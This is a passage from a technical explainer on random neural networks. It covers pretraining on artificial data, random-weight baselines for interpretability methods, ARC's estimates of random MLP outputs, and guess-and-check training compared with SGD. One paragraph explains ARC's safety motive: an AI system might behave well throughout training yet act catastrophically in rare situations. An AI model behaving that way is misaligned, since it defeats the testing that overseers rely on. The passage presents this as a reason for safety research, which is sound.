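He then tested the trained transformer on real text without training it on any. He compared it with a Markov model, which predicts the next character by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformer did clearly better on Wikipedia, a German book and program code, and larger transformers did better than small ones. On most of the artificial tests, the transformer did not beat the Markov model, and it failed even on strings of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse.

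When trained further on Wikipedia or Linux source code, the pre-trained model reached its final level about a million sequences sooner than a model starting from random weights, and the final levels were about the same. This saving doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences used in pre-training, so the method reduces total training only if the pre-trained model is reused for many later tasks.

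### Why random rules can teach something general

Suppose each generator c comes up with probability p(c) and gives a sequence x the probability p_c(x). A learner that predicts this mixture perfectly gives x the probability

m(x) = Σ p(c) p_c(x).

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. On a sequence from generator c, the learner's total loss in bits therefore exceeds the loss of someone who knew c all along by at most

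log₂(1 / p(c)).

With 1,024 equally likely generators, the extra loss is at most 10 bits for the whole sequence, however long it is. Over 512 characters, that is about 0.02 bits per character. Most of the extra loss occurs early in the sequence, while several generators still fit the characters so far.

Random networks are useful generators of training data because their outputs range from constant to nearly chaotic, and simple patterns are common. A learner trained on millions of different rules can't store them all, so it does better with general methods, such as predicting that what followed a character before will follow it again. This approach assumes that real data also come from some computational process. It needs an assumption because, as Bloem points out, no method can beat all others on every conceivable dataset.

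The same bound shows why this training can't supply facts about the world. If a text depends on a million bits of facts, such as the names of cities and the dates of wars, a random generator would contain exactly these facts with a probability of about 2 to the power of −1,000,000. The bound therefore allows a million bits of extra loss, as much as a model would incur by learning the facts from the text itself. TabPFN has the same limitation. It can find that a column of blood pressures predicts a disease, but only from the labelled rows, since nothing in its artificial tables was about blood or disease.

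### Language models that start on cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, following a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used small random convolutional networks as the rules. Each grid had 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states. They drew a new network for every run, kept its weights fixed, and discarded runs that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less, as too predictable. They turned each 2 × 2 block of cells into one of 10,000 tokens and trained a language model to predict the next token.

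After training the model on 164 million such tokens, Lee and colleagues replaced its embeddings and output layer with new random ones and trained the whole model on text. The table gives the perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters after 9 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Data before the main training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
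| None | 14.66 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 |
| Web text (C4) | 14.69 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 |

The automata lowered perplexity by 5.7%, and by about as much in models with 3 billion parameters. Even 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text in the first stage did not lower it as much. Benchmark gains were less consistent. On BigBench-Lite, a set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts per question but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one attempt.

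Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, since resetting them to random values hurt performance the most. Before training on text, the models also had 22 times as many heads that showed the matching behaviour of induction heads as random models did. This fits the idea that training on the automata teaches a model to find a rule in its context and apply it. The feed-forward layers seem to have stored details of the automata, because keeping them made results on web text slightly worse.

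The rules that generate training data can also come from formal languages and simple algorithms instead of a random network. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used these sources for only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. Their models then reached the usual loss with 55% of the original text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

### A better starting scale removes the gain

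Lee and colleagues checked whether better starting weights could explain their result. In a smaller model, a special way of drawing the attention weights lowered perplexity only from 17.83 to 17.81, while the automata lowered it to 16.32. But they did not test the scale of the embeddings in this check.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4%. The initial embeddings had a standard deviation of 1, and all other initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. When they used 0.02 for the embeddings too, the model without automata data improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared. In this set-up, at least, the automata data seems to have mainly made up for a poor choice of starting weights. They did not tune the amount of automata data under the new scale in this experiment,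 but they tuned that amount in later ones.

There, automata and nested brackets both helped when text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens, even against the best initialisation, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The runs with artificial data also used extra compute. When total compute was fixed, training again on the same 100 million tokens of text lowered the loss more than any of the artificial data did. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from automata. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark gains at larger scales, but according to Stern and colleagues it does not claim a lower loss on text and did not vary the initialisation.

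The effect may be small partly because the model forgets its earlier training. Stern and colleagues found that a model's ability to predict automata began to decline as soon as training switched to text. Including automata as 5% of every batch preserved the ability but did not significantly improve the model's predictions of text.

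## Interpretability methods tested on random networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network, for example which pixels determined a label or where a language model stores a fact. Their results are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One check is to run the same method on a random network with the same architecture. If the method is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, it should give a different result for one that has learned nothing. The comparison of brain-prediction scores for trained and untrained image networks used this check.

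*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The paper proposes a formal test for neural networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomly re-initialised versions of it, and count the number m of random versions that score at least as high. The p-value is then

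(1 + m) / (B + 1).

If 4 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, this is 5/101, or about 0.05.

Shuffling the labels is a more familiar check, but some results pass it too easily. *PhysSAE* (2026) searches networks trained to solve equations from physics for internal quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so every smooth quantity passes, even though an untrained network also computes many smooth functions. The paper therefore compares each trained network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of this group.

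### Saliency maps and probes

Random baselines became well known through tests of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change if a pixel's value rose slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps changed a lot. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data.

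Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signs in the map, which show whether a pixel counts for or against a class, lost their correlation with those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

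*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passes the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and an incorrect map can also depend on them.

For language models, researchers usually used probes, which are readouts fit to a network's internal activity to see whether it contains some property, such as a word's part of speech. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) included untrained LSTMs in its comparison. The table shows how often probes identified the part of speech correctly.

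| Network | Word embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.2% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Trained to translate | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained as a language model | 90.2% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Trained to reproduce its input | 89.6% | 92.4% | 80.8% |

A probe can identify a word's part of speech with 90% accuracy from the word alone, because most words are usually used as the same part of speech. The first random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which helps with ambiguous cases. Training the network to translate or to predict words raises accuracy by only about two percentage points in that layer, and by five or six in the second. Part of speech is harder to read from a network trained to reproduce its input than from an untrained one.

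The gap between trained and random networks can be much larger on other tasks. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that random versions of two multilingual models did better than always guessing the most common answer but far worse than the trained versions. *No Training Required* (2019) recommends random encoders, including echo state networks, as a strong baseline for classifying whole sentences, though the encoders receive pretrained word embeddings.

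*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test to BERT, a language model from Google, by comparing it with 100 versions that have random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Each probe had 768 inputs and only about 900 sentences to learn from, so the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the result doesn't show that BERT represents nothing about sentiment. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model's middle layers than on those of the random versions.

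In another experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained embeddings of a small language model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings and about 38% using the last random layer. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear in the final layers. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in its embeddings. Because the embeddings were also trained, this baseline isolates what the later layers add.

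### Sparse autoencoders and explanation scores

Probes test for properties that researchers have chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find a model's features without such a list. Many single units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE approximates the model's hidden state x as

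x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the d's are directions, m is far larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. The z's are called latents. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce x as closely as possible with few active latents. For a model of width 512, an SAE with 64 latents per dimension has 32,768 of them, of which perhaps 32 are active at a time.

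There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe them. It reads passages in which a latent is strongly active and writes an explanation, such as "names of relatives". It then reads the explanation alongside passages with some words marked, and judges whether the marks show where the latent was active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

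Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The last column shows how widely a typical latent's activity was spread over different tokens.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Explanation score in the largest model | Spread over tokens |
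|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance | Grows with depth |
| Before the first update | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised | Random | Random, at the trained scale | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, at the trained scale | Similar to trained | Low |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance | High throughout |

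Two measures of how well the SAE reproduced the hidden states were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The explanation scores differed more in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. One common metric measures how much worse a model's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real hidden state. It can't be used to compare trained and random models, because a random model's predictions are bad either way.

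The control helps explain the high scores. In an ordinary random model, the token "cat" has the same embedding every time it appears, and the residual connections carry that embedding through the layers. A latent that responds only to "cat" is therefore easy to learn, and a one-word explanation predicts its activity almost perfectly. In the control, "cat" gets a new vector at every occurrence, so no latent can respond to it consistently. Heap and colleagues also show with small examples that random layers can preserve superposition in their input, and may make activity look sparser than it was. They don't settle which of these effects produces the high scores in the large models.

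The measure in the last column is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. High entropy isn't proof of abstract features, though, since the control had high entropy too and its latents were close to inexplicable. Combining entropy with the explanation score gives better evidence than either measure alone, because only the trained models had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain.

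### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the directions d stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that determine when a latent responds stayed random. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on explanations and 0.73 on a test of targeted changes to the model's knowledge, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

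The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting value, so training can still change it substantially. In all three versions, the rest of the SAE was also fitted to the trained model. The result still counts against the scores, because researchers had treated them as evidence that an SAE finds the model's true features.

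Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Heap and colleagues mainly used TopK, so their results don't come from using an especially weak type of SAE.

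### Concepts that random models lack

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) got a very different result with random models in *The Signs Were Always There*. Their method, which has no trained parts, feeds a model one token at a time and records only whether each number in the hidden state is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they took 50 example words and looked for dimensions whose sign separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary. A concept counted as detectable if its best dimension scored at least 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

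All 175 concepts were detectable in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 168 of 171 were detectable in trained Mistral 7B. With random weights, none were detectable in Qwen or Gemma, and 11 of 175 were detectable in Mistral. Nalagatla and colleagues also ran a search that starts from a single token and looks for groups of tokens with similar signs. From 200 starting tokens, it found no groups in the random Qwen and Gemma models and one in the random Mistral model, which included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo", words with no obvious meaning in common. The control used only one random seed per model, but the difference is so large that other seeds would probably give similar results.

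Randomly initialised Qwen and Gemma models still averaged about 0.6. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the input embeddings, but chance could explain it equally well, because the score comes from the best of thousands of dimensions. In their tests on trained models, even arbitrary sets of 50 words reached 0.63 to 0.65.

The two findings are compatible because a latent that responds only to "cat" gets an excellent explanation score, whereas a concept such as animals requires "cat", "dog" and "horse" to have something in common. In a fully random model, the embeddings of these words are as unrelated as those of any other three words, and the random layers have no information for grouping them. The low entropies that Heap and colleagues found also indicate that the latents of random models mostly respond to single tokens.

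Nalagatla and colleagues correctly conclude that the structure they detect requires training, but most of the necessary training may be in the embeddings. They could detect between 163 and 175 concepts in each model using only the signs of the trained embedding matrix. A stricter control would keep those embeddings and randomise the later layers, as Heap and colleagues did in one version. Many concepts would probably still be detectable, much as the locations of places were in Pythia-160M.

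Nalagatla and colleagues plotted every dimension of the hidden state across the layers and found that the lines formed a diamond lattice whatever the prompt. Random models for text, images and sound also produced the lattice, which ruled out training as its cause, and training only made the lattice uneven.

### When the mapping is too flexible

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and test it by changing the network's hidden state. Consider the task of deciding whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

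(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is no. One possible algorithm works out whether the left pair is equal and stores the result. Replacing that stored value with the one from another input, D, E, F, F, where the left pair is unequal, makes both pairs count as unequal and changes the answer to yes. If the network follows this algorithm, copying the part of its hidden state that holds this value from one run to the other should change its answer in the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

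The stored value may be spread over many units, so researchers fit a reversible function, the alignment map, which rearranges the hidden state so that the value sits in known positions. They swap the contents of those positions and then reverse the map. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that every possible answer can be produced from each layer's hidden state. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

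Sutter and colleagues fitted such maps even to networks that couldn't solve the task. On the pairs task, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a small random network with the best of five seeds, compared with 50% for guessing. They also used sentences like "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave the ticket to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the answer. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched random Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy on new examples. The largest of these models only began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps.

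A flexible map can do much of the computation itself. For the language models, Sutter and colleagues used a network with up to eight layers as the map and fitted it to examples with the algorithm's answers. As with masks and trained embeddings, the information about the task came from the trained part, while the random model only had to preserve enough about the sentence. Simpler maps did distinguish trained models from random ones. Maps with one or two layers also came to match perfectly as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, so the complexity of the map needed indicates something about training even where accuracy alone doesn't.

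Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In practice, linear maps are a reasonable default. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a variable non-linearly. But it also cites small recurrent networks that do, so a search limited to linear maps could miss variables that a network stores.

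### Estimating a random network's output without running it

Success on a random network is a warning sign in all these cases, but it is the aim of one line of work, because random weights make a network's average behaviour easier to predict. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, calculate the average output of an ordinary layered network over random inputs directly from its weights. The usual method is to run the network on many sampled inputs and average the results.

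For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the average output can be calculated exactly if the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Each unit's weighted sum of inputs then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to the length |w| of its list of weights. After the ReLU, the unit's average is |w|/√(2π), or about 0.40|w|. For example, if two units have weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.4), their lengths are 1 and 0.5. With output weights of 2 and −1, the network's average output is 2 × 0.40 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.60.

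In the next layer, each total is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs and follows a bell curve only approximately. Wu and colleagues therefore summarise the whole distribution with cumulants, which they pass from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the averages of the units, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for an exact bell curve, so they describe departures from it.

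The weights transform the cumulants simply. For example, a list of averages m becomes Wm, and a covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ. The activation function is harder to handle, so the algorithm writes it as a series of polynomials and drops the small terms. These terms involve powers of the covariance between units, which is typically about 1/√n in a random network of width n. For 256 units that is about 0.06, and its square is about 0.004. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm has to separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

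Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run uses roughly n² operations per layer. The number of operations therefore grows as n²/ε² for sampling, but as n/ε² for the best new algorithm. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and applies only when the required error is small.

The tests used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised them for the hardware.

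The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. An event that happens twice in a million runs will almost certainly not occur in 5,695 samples, so sampling gives an estimate of zero. For events about that rare, the new method had a typical error of under 30% with a similar amount of computation. This matters to ARC because an AI system might behave well on every input in training and still do something catastrophic in rare situations. If researchers could calculate the probability of such behaviour from the weights, they could train the system to make it less likely without having observed it.

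### Why trained networks are harder

The method relies on the weights being random. When a unit adds up many terms with independent random weights, the total approximately follows a bell curve, and the deviations are small and can be accounted for in order of size. Training can make particular combinations of units very important. For example, a trained unit might respond only when three specific units in the layer below are active together. An algorithm that tracks only averages and covariances would miss this, and tracking every combination of three among 256 units would require tracking over 2.7 million combinations.

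Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of the problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary SGD, perhaps because the small network stopped being random as soon as training began.

ARC compares the project to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The next step would be to give the algorithm extra information about which combinations matter and update that information after every training step. One idea is to split the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part that the present method could handle. ARC hasn't yet shown that this works. The present method also needs a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and no such formula exists for ordinary text or photographs.

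## Drawing weights at random until a network fits the data

The simplest way to train a network is to draw all its weights at random, check whether it gets every training example right, and draw again if it doesn't. This procedure, known as guess-and-check, is far too slow for practical use. But it doesn't use gradient descent, so how well the resulting networks do on new data depends only on the architecture, the distribution the weights are drawn from, and the training examples. Comparing them with networks trained by SGD therefore helps measure what gradient descent adds.

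### How often random weights produce each function

Many different weight settings give the same function. For example, doubling all the weights in a ReLU layer without biases doubles its output, which changes the size of the logits but not their order. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) therefore asked how often random weights produce each function. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the function it computes, and P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function f.

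These shares can be very unequal even for a single unit. Suppose a unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w₁, w₂ and b drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible input pairs, so equal shares would be 6.25% each. But the unit outputs 1 for every input pair in 27.7% of draws, and 0 for every pair in another 27.7%, because the bias b is included in all four sums and they therefore tend to have the same sign. The unit computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) in just 1.5% of draws, and it never computes XOR (1 only if exactly one input is 1).

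Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven such inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were all equally probable, the same function would practically never come up twice, even in the team's largest sample of ten billion draws. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the one in place r had a probability of about

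P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r).

The most common function therefore appears in about 1.1% of draws, and the tenth most common in about 0.11%. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

If the formula holds for all functions, including those too rare to observe, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and about half of all draws give functions outside the 10¹⁹ most common ones. So many random networks compute something rare, even though a few functions are extremely common.

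### Why common functions are simple

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens strings that contain repeated pieces. A function that always outputs 0, or that copies one of its inputs, gives a repetitive string that compresses well. All the common functions had low complexity.

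Information theory explains why. Suppose a function comes up once in 1,000 draws. An efficient code gives common functions short names, and this one needs only about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution can reconstruct the code, so a description of these two plus 10 bits is enough to specify the function. If the architecture itself is easy to describe, every common function must have a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

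P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

Under the bound, a simple function can still be rare. The bound would also hold for a network that produced every function equally often, so it can't prove that a network is biased, only that any bias must favour simplicity. The team therefore also tested a larger case, a four-layer convolutional network that classified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler.

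### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of simplicity bias to test whether it makes networks generalise. They used tanh networks on the same seven-input problem. Large random weights push such networks into the chaotic phase, which weakens the bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64.

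When the target function was simple, networks that started with weights eight times the usual scale made far more errors on the test inputs than networks that started at the usual scale. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training inputs, gets half of the test inputs wrong on average, whatever the target.

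Even at the larger scale, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the much greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so ten more bits of complexity mean 1,024 times as many functions. If each of them is also 1,024 times less probable, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. The team found roughly this at the usual scale. If each is only 32 times less probable, a draw is 32 times as likely to produce a function ten bits more complex, and nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

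### Which designs favour simple functions

In ReLU networks, the scale of the weights hardly affected the bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that this is peculiar to the ReLU. They ran random networks on a grid of two-dimensional points, much as Neylon did to make his pictures, and measured the complexity of the resulting images. One of their measures is the average frequency of the waves that make up an image, weighted by the strength of each wave. Fine detail requires high frequencies, so it raises the score.

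Nearly all random ReLU networks had low complexity, at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation function, and layer normalisation stopped it from depending on the scale of the weights. Multiplying two signals together, as gated units do, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect.

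Current language models combine gated units with residual connections and normalisation, which have opposing effects on complexity. Teney and colleagues found that random transformers produce low-complexity sequences, and that changing the architecture can raise or lower this complexity.

They also designed a network with no preference for low frequencies, which computes functions that look like white noise when its weights are random. Gradient descent can train it, but they describe it as practically useless. A preference for complexity can help on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where neighbouring inputs have very different answers. Simplicity bias therefore depends on the network's design, and researchers may have settled on designs that have it partly because it suits their data.

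### Why a random solution can generalise

Let P(S) be the probability that a random network gets every example in the training set S right. Guess-and-check then returns a function f that fits the data with probability

P(f) / P(S).

In Bayesian terms, P(f) is the prior and this ratio is the posterior. Suppose one simple function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 fits the data, and so do 100 complex functions, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Guess-and-check then returns the simple function 91% of the time.

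If P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training examples, is not too small, a network found this way will probably also do well on new data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of getting 1,000 randomly chosen examples right. If P(S) is 10⁻²⁰, then networks with error rates of 10% or more can make up only a tiny fraction of those that fit.

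Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that makes this precise. For m training examples, the average error ε of guess-and-check networks satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. With 1,000 examples, P(S) = 10⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 5.5%. If the labels are random and P(S) is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 51%, which is no better than tossing a coin. So the guarantee depends on a match between the architecture's bias and the data.

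The theorem covers networks drawn at random. To apply it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD also picks almost uniformly among the weights that fit the data.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that networks generalise mainly because well-generalising solutions fill more of weight space than badly generalising ones. SGD would then find good solutions simply because there are more of them. (Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems also rely on this idea.)

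Small differences in width between low-loss regions can lead to enormous differences in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows that if one region is twice as wide as another along each of N weights, its volume is 2^N times as large. A region that is only 1% wider in each of 10,000 directions has about 10⁴³ times the volume. Many small regions can also add up to a large volume, so a good solution doesn't have to lie in an especially wide region.

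Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with random drawing in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each set of answers on the test data came up. They then estimated how often random drawing would give the same answers, using a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities agreed well for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on images, film reviews and radar data. The team concluded that SGD is not the main reason networks generalise, though the choice of optimiser and its settings make smaller differences.

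This is good evidence that SGD and random drawing favour many of the same functions. But the results for random drawing rely on the infinite-width approximation, and in most experiments the team stopped training as soon as a network got every training example right, although SGD can still improve a network after that point.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. Each training set had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet has over 10,000 weights, enough to classify all the training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks they kept were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD.

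This result holds only for networks with similar losses. A network that already classifies everything correctly can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, so the team rescaled all networks' weights to a standard size and compared networks in the same range of losses. Chiang notes in slides on the paper that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because it reaches lower losses than most guess-and-check networks. For larger training sets, the team replaced guess-and-check with searches that improve the weights step by step without gradients. These searches also found networks that generalised about as well as SGD's, but Chiang acknowledges that they don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

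### SGD from a better start

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem in these experiments. They repeated the test with 2,000 LeNets, each fitted to 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. When the initial weights were drawn between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the standard scale for ReLU networks, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check didn't change, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not affect its classifications.

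For a layer with 256 inputs, weights between −1 and 1 have about 43 times the variance that the 2/n rule prescribes, which makes the logits huge. If the correct class's logit leads by 20, the loss is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the gradient is almost zero. SGD therefore practically stops as soon as every training image is on the right side of the decision boundary, even if some are very close to it. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the training images, which helps the network classify new images.

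Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These already classified all the training images correctly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images and made them about as good as networks trained from an ordinary initialisation. So in this task, SGD reaches only a small part of the solutions that fit the data.

That counts clearly against the idea that SGD merely picks a typical solution, but it leaves a large role for the architecture. A random solution got 82.8% of new digits right, compared with 50% for guessing, and SGD added another 13.5 points. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came without gradient descent.

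### Conflicting results on width and depth

If the architecture explains generalisation, changing it should affect random solutions and those found by SGD in the same way. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while the accuracy of random solutions stayed about the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found decision boundaries further from the training images in wider networks. Adding layers made random solutions generalise worse, while SGD's solutions either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

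Chiang and colleagues had reported that random solutions improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this when they, like Chiang and colleagues, rescaled the networks by the overall size of their weights. When they rescaled by how sharply the output can change with the input, random solutions with similar losses got worse as width increased. Because the result depends on how losses are compared between architectures, Peleg and Hein rely mainly on plain test accuracy.

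Theorists have since studied matrix factorisation, where a product of several matrices has to reproduce a target matrix from partial information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and better as their number grows. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found. Greater width probably hurts because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent, so the known entries give little information about the others. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, which helps if the target is also simple. Image classifiers need not behave the same way, so there may be no general rule about how width and depth affect random solutions.

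### Counting solutions for larger training sets

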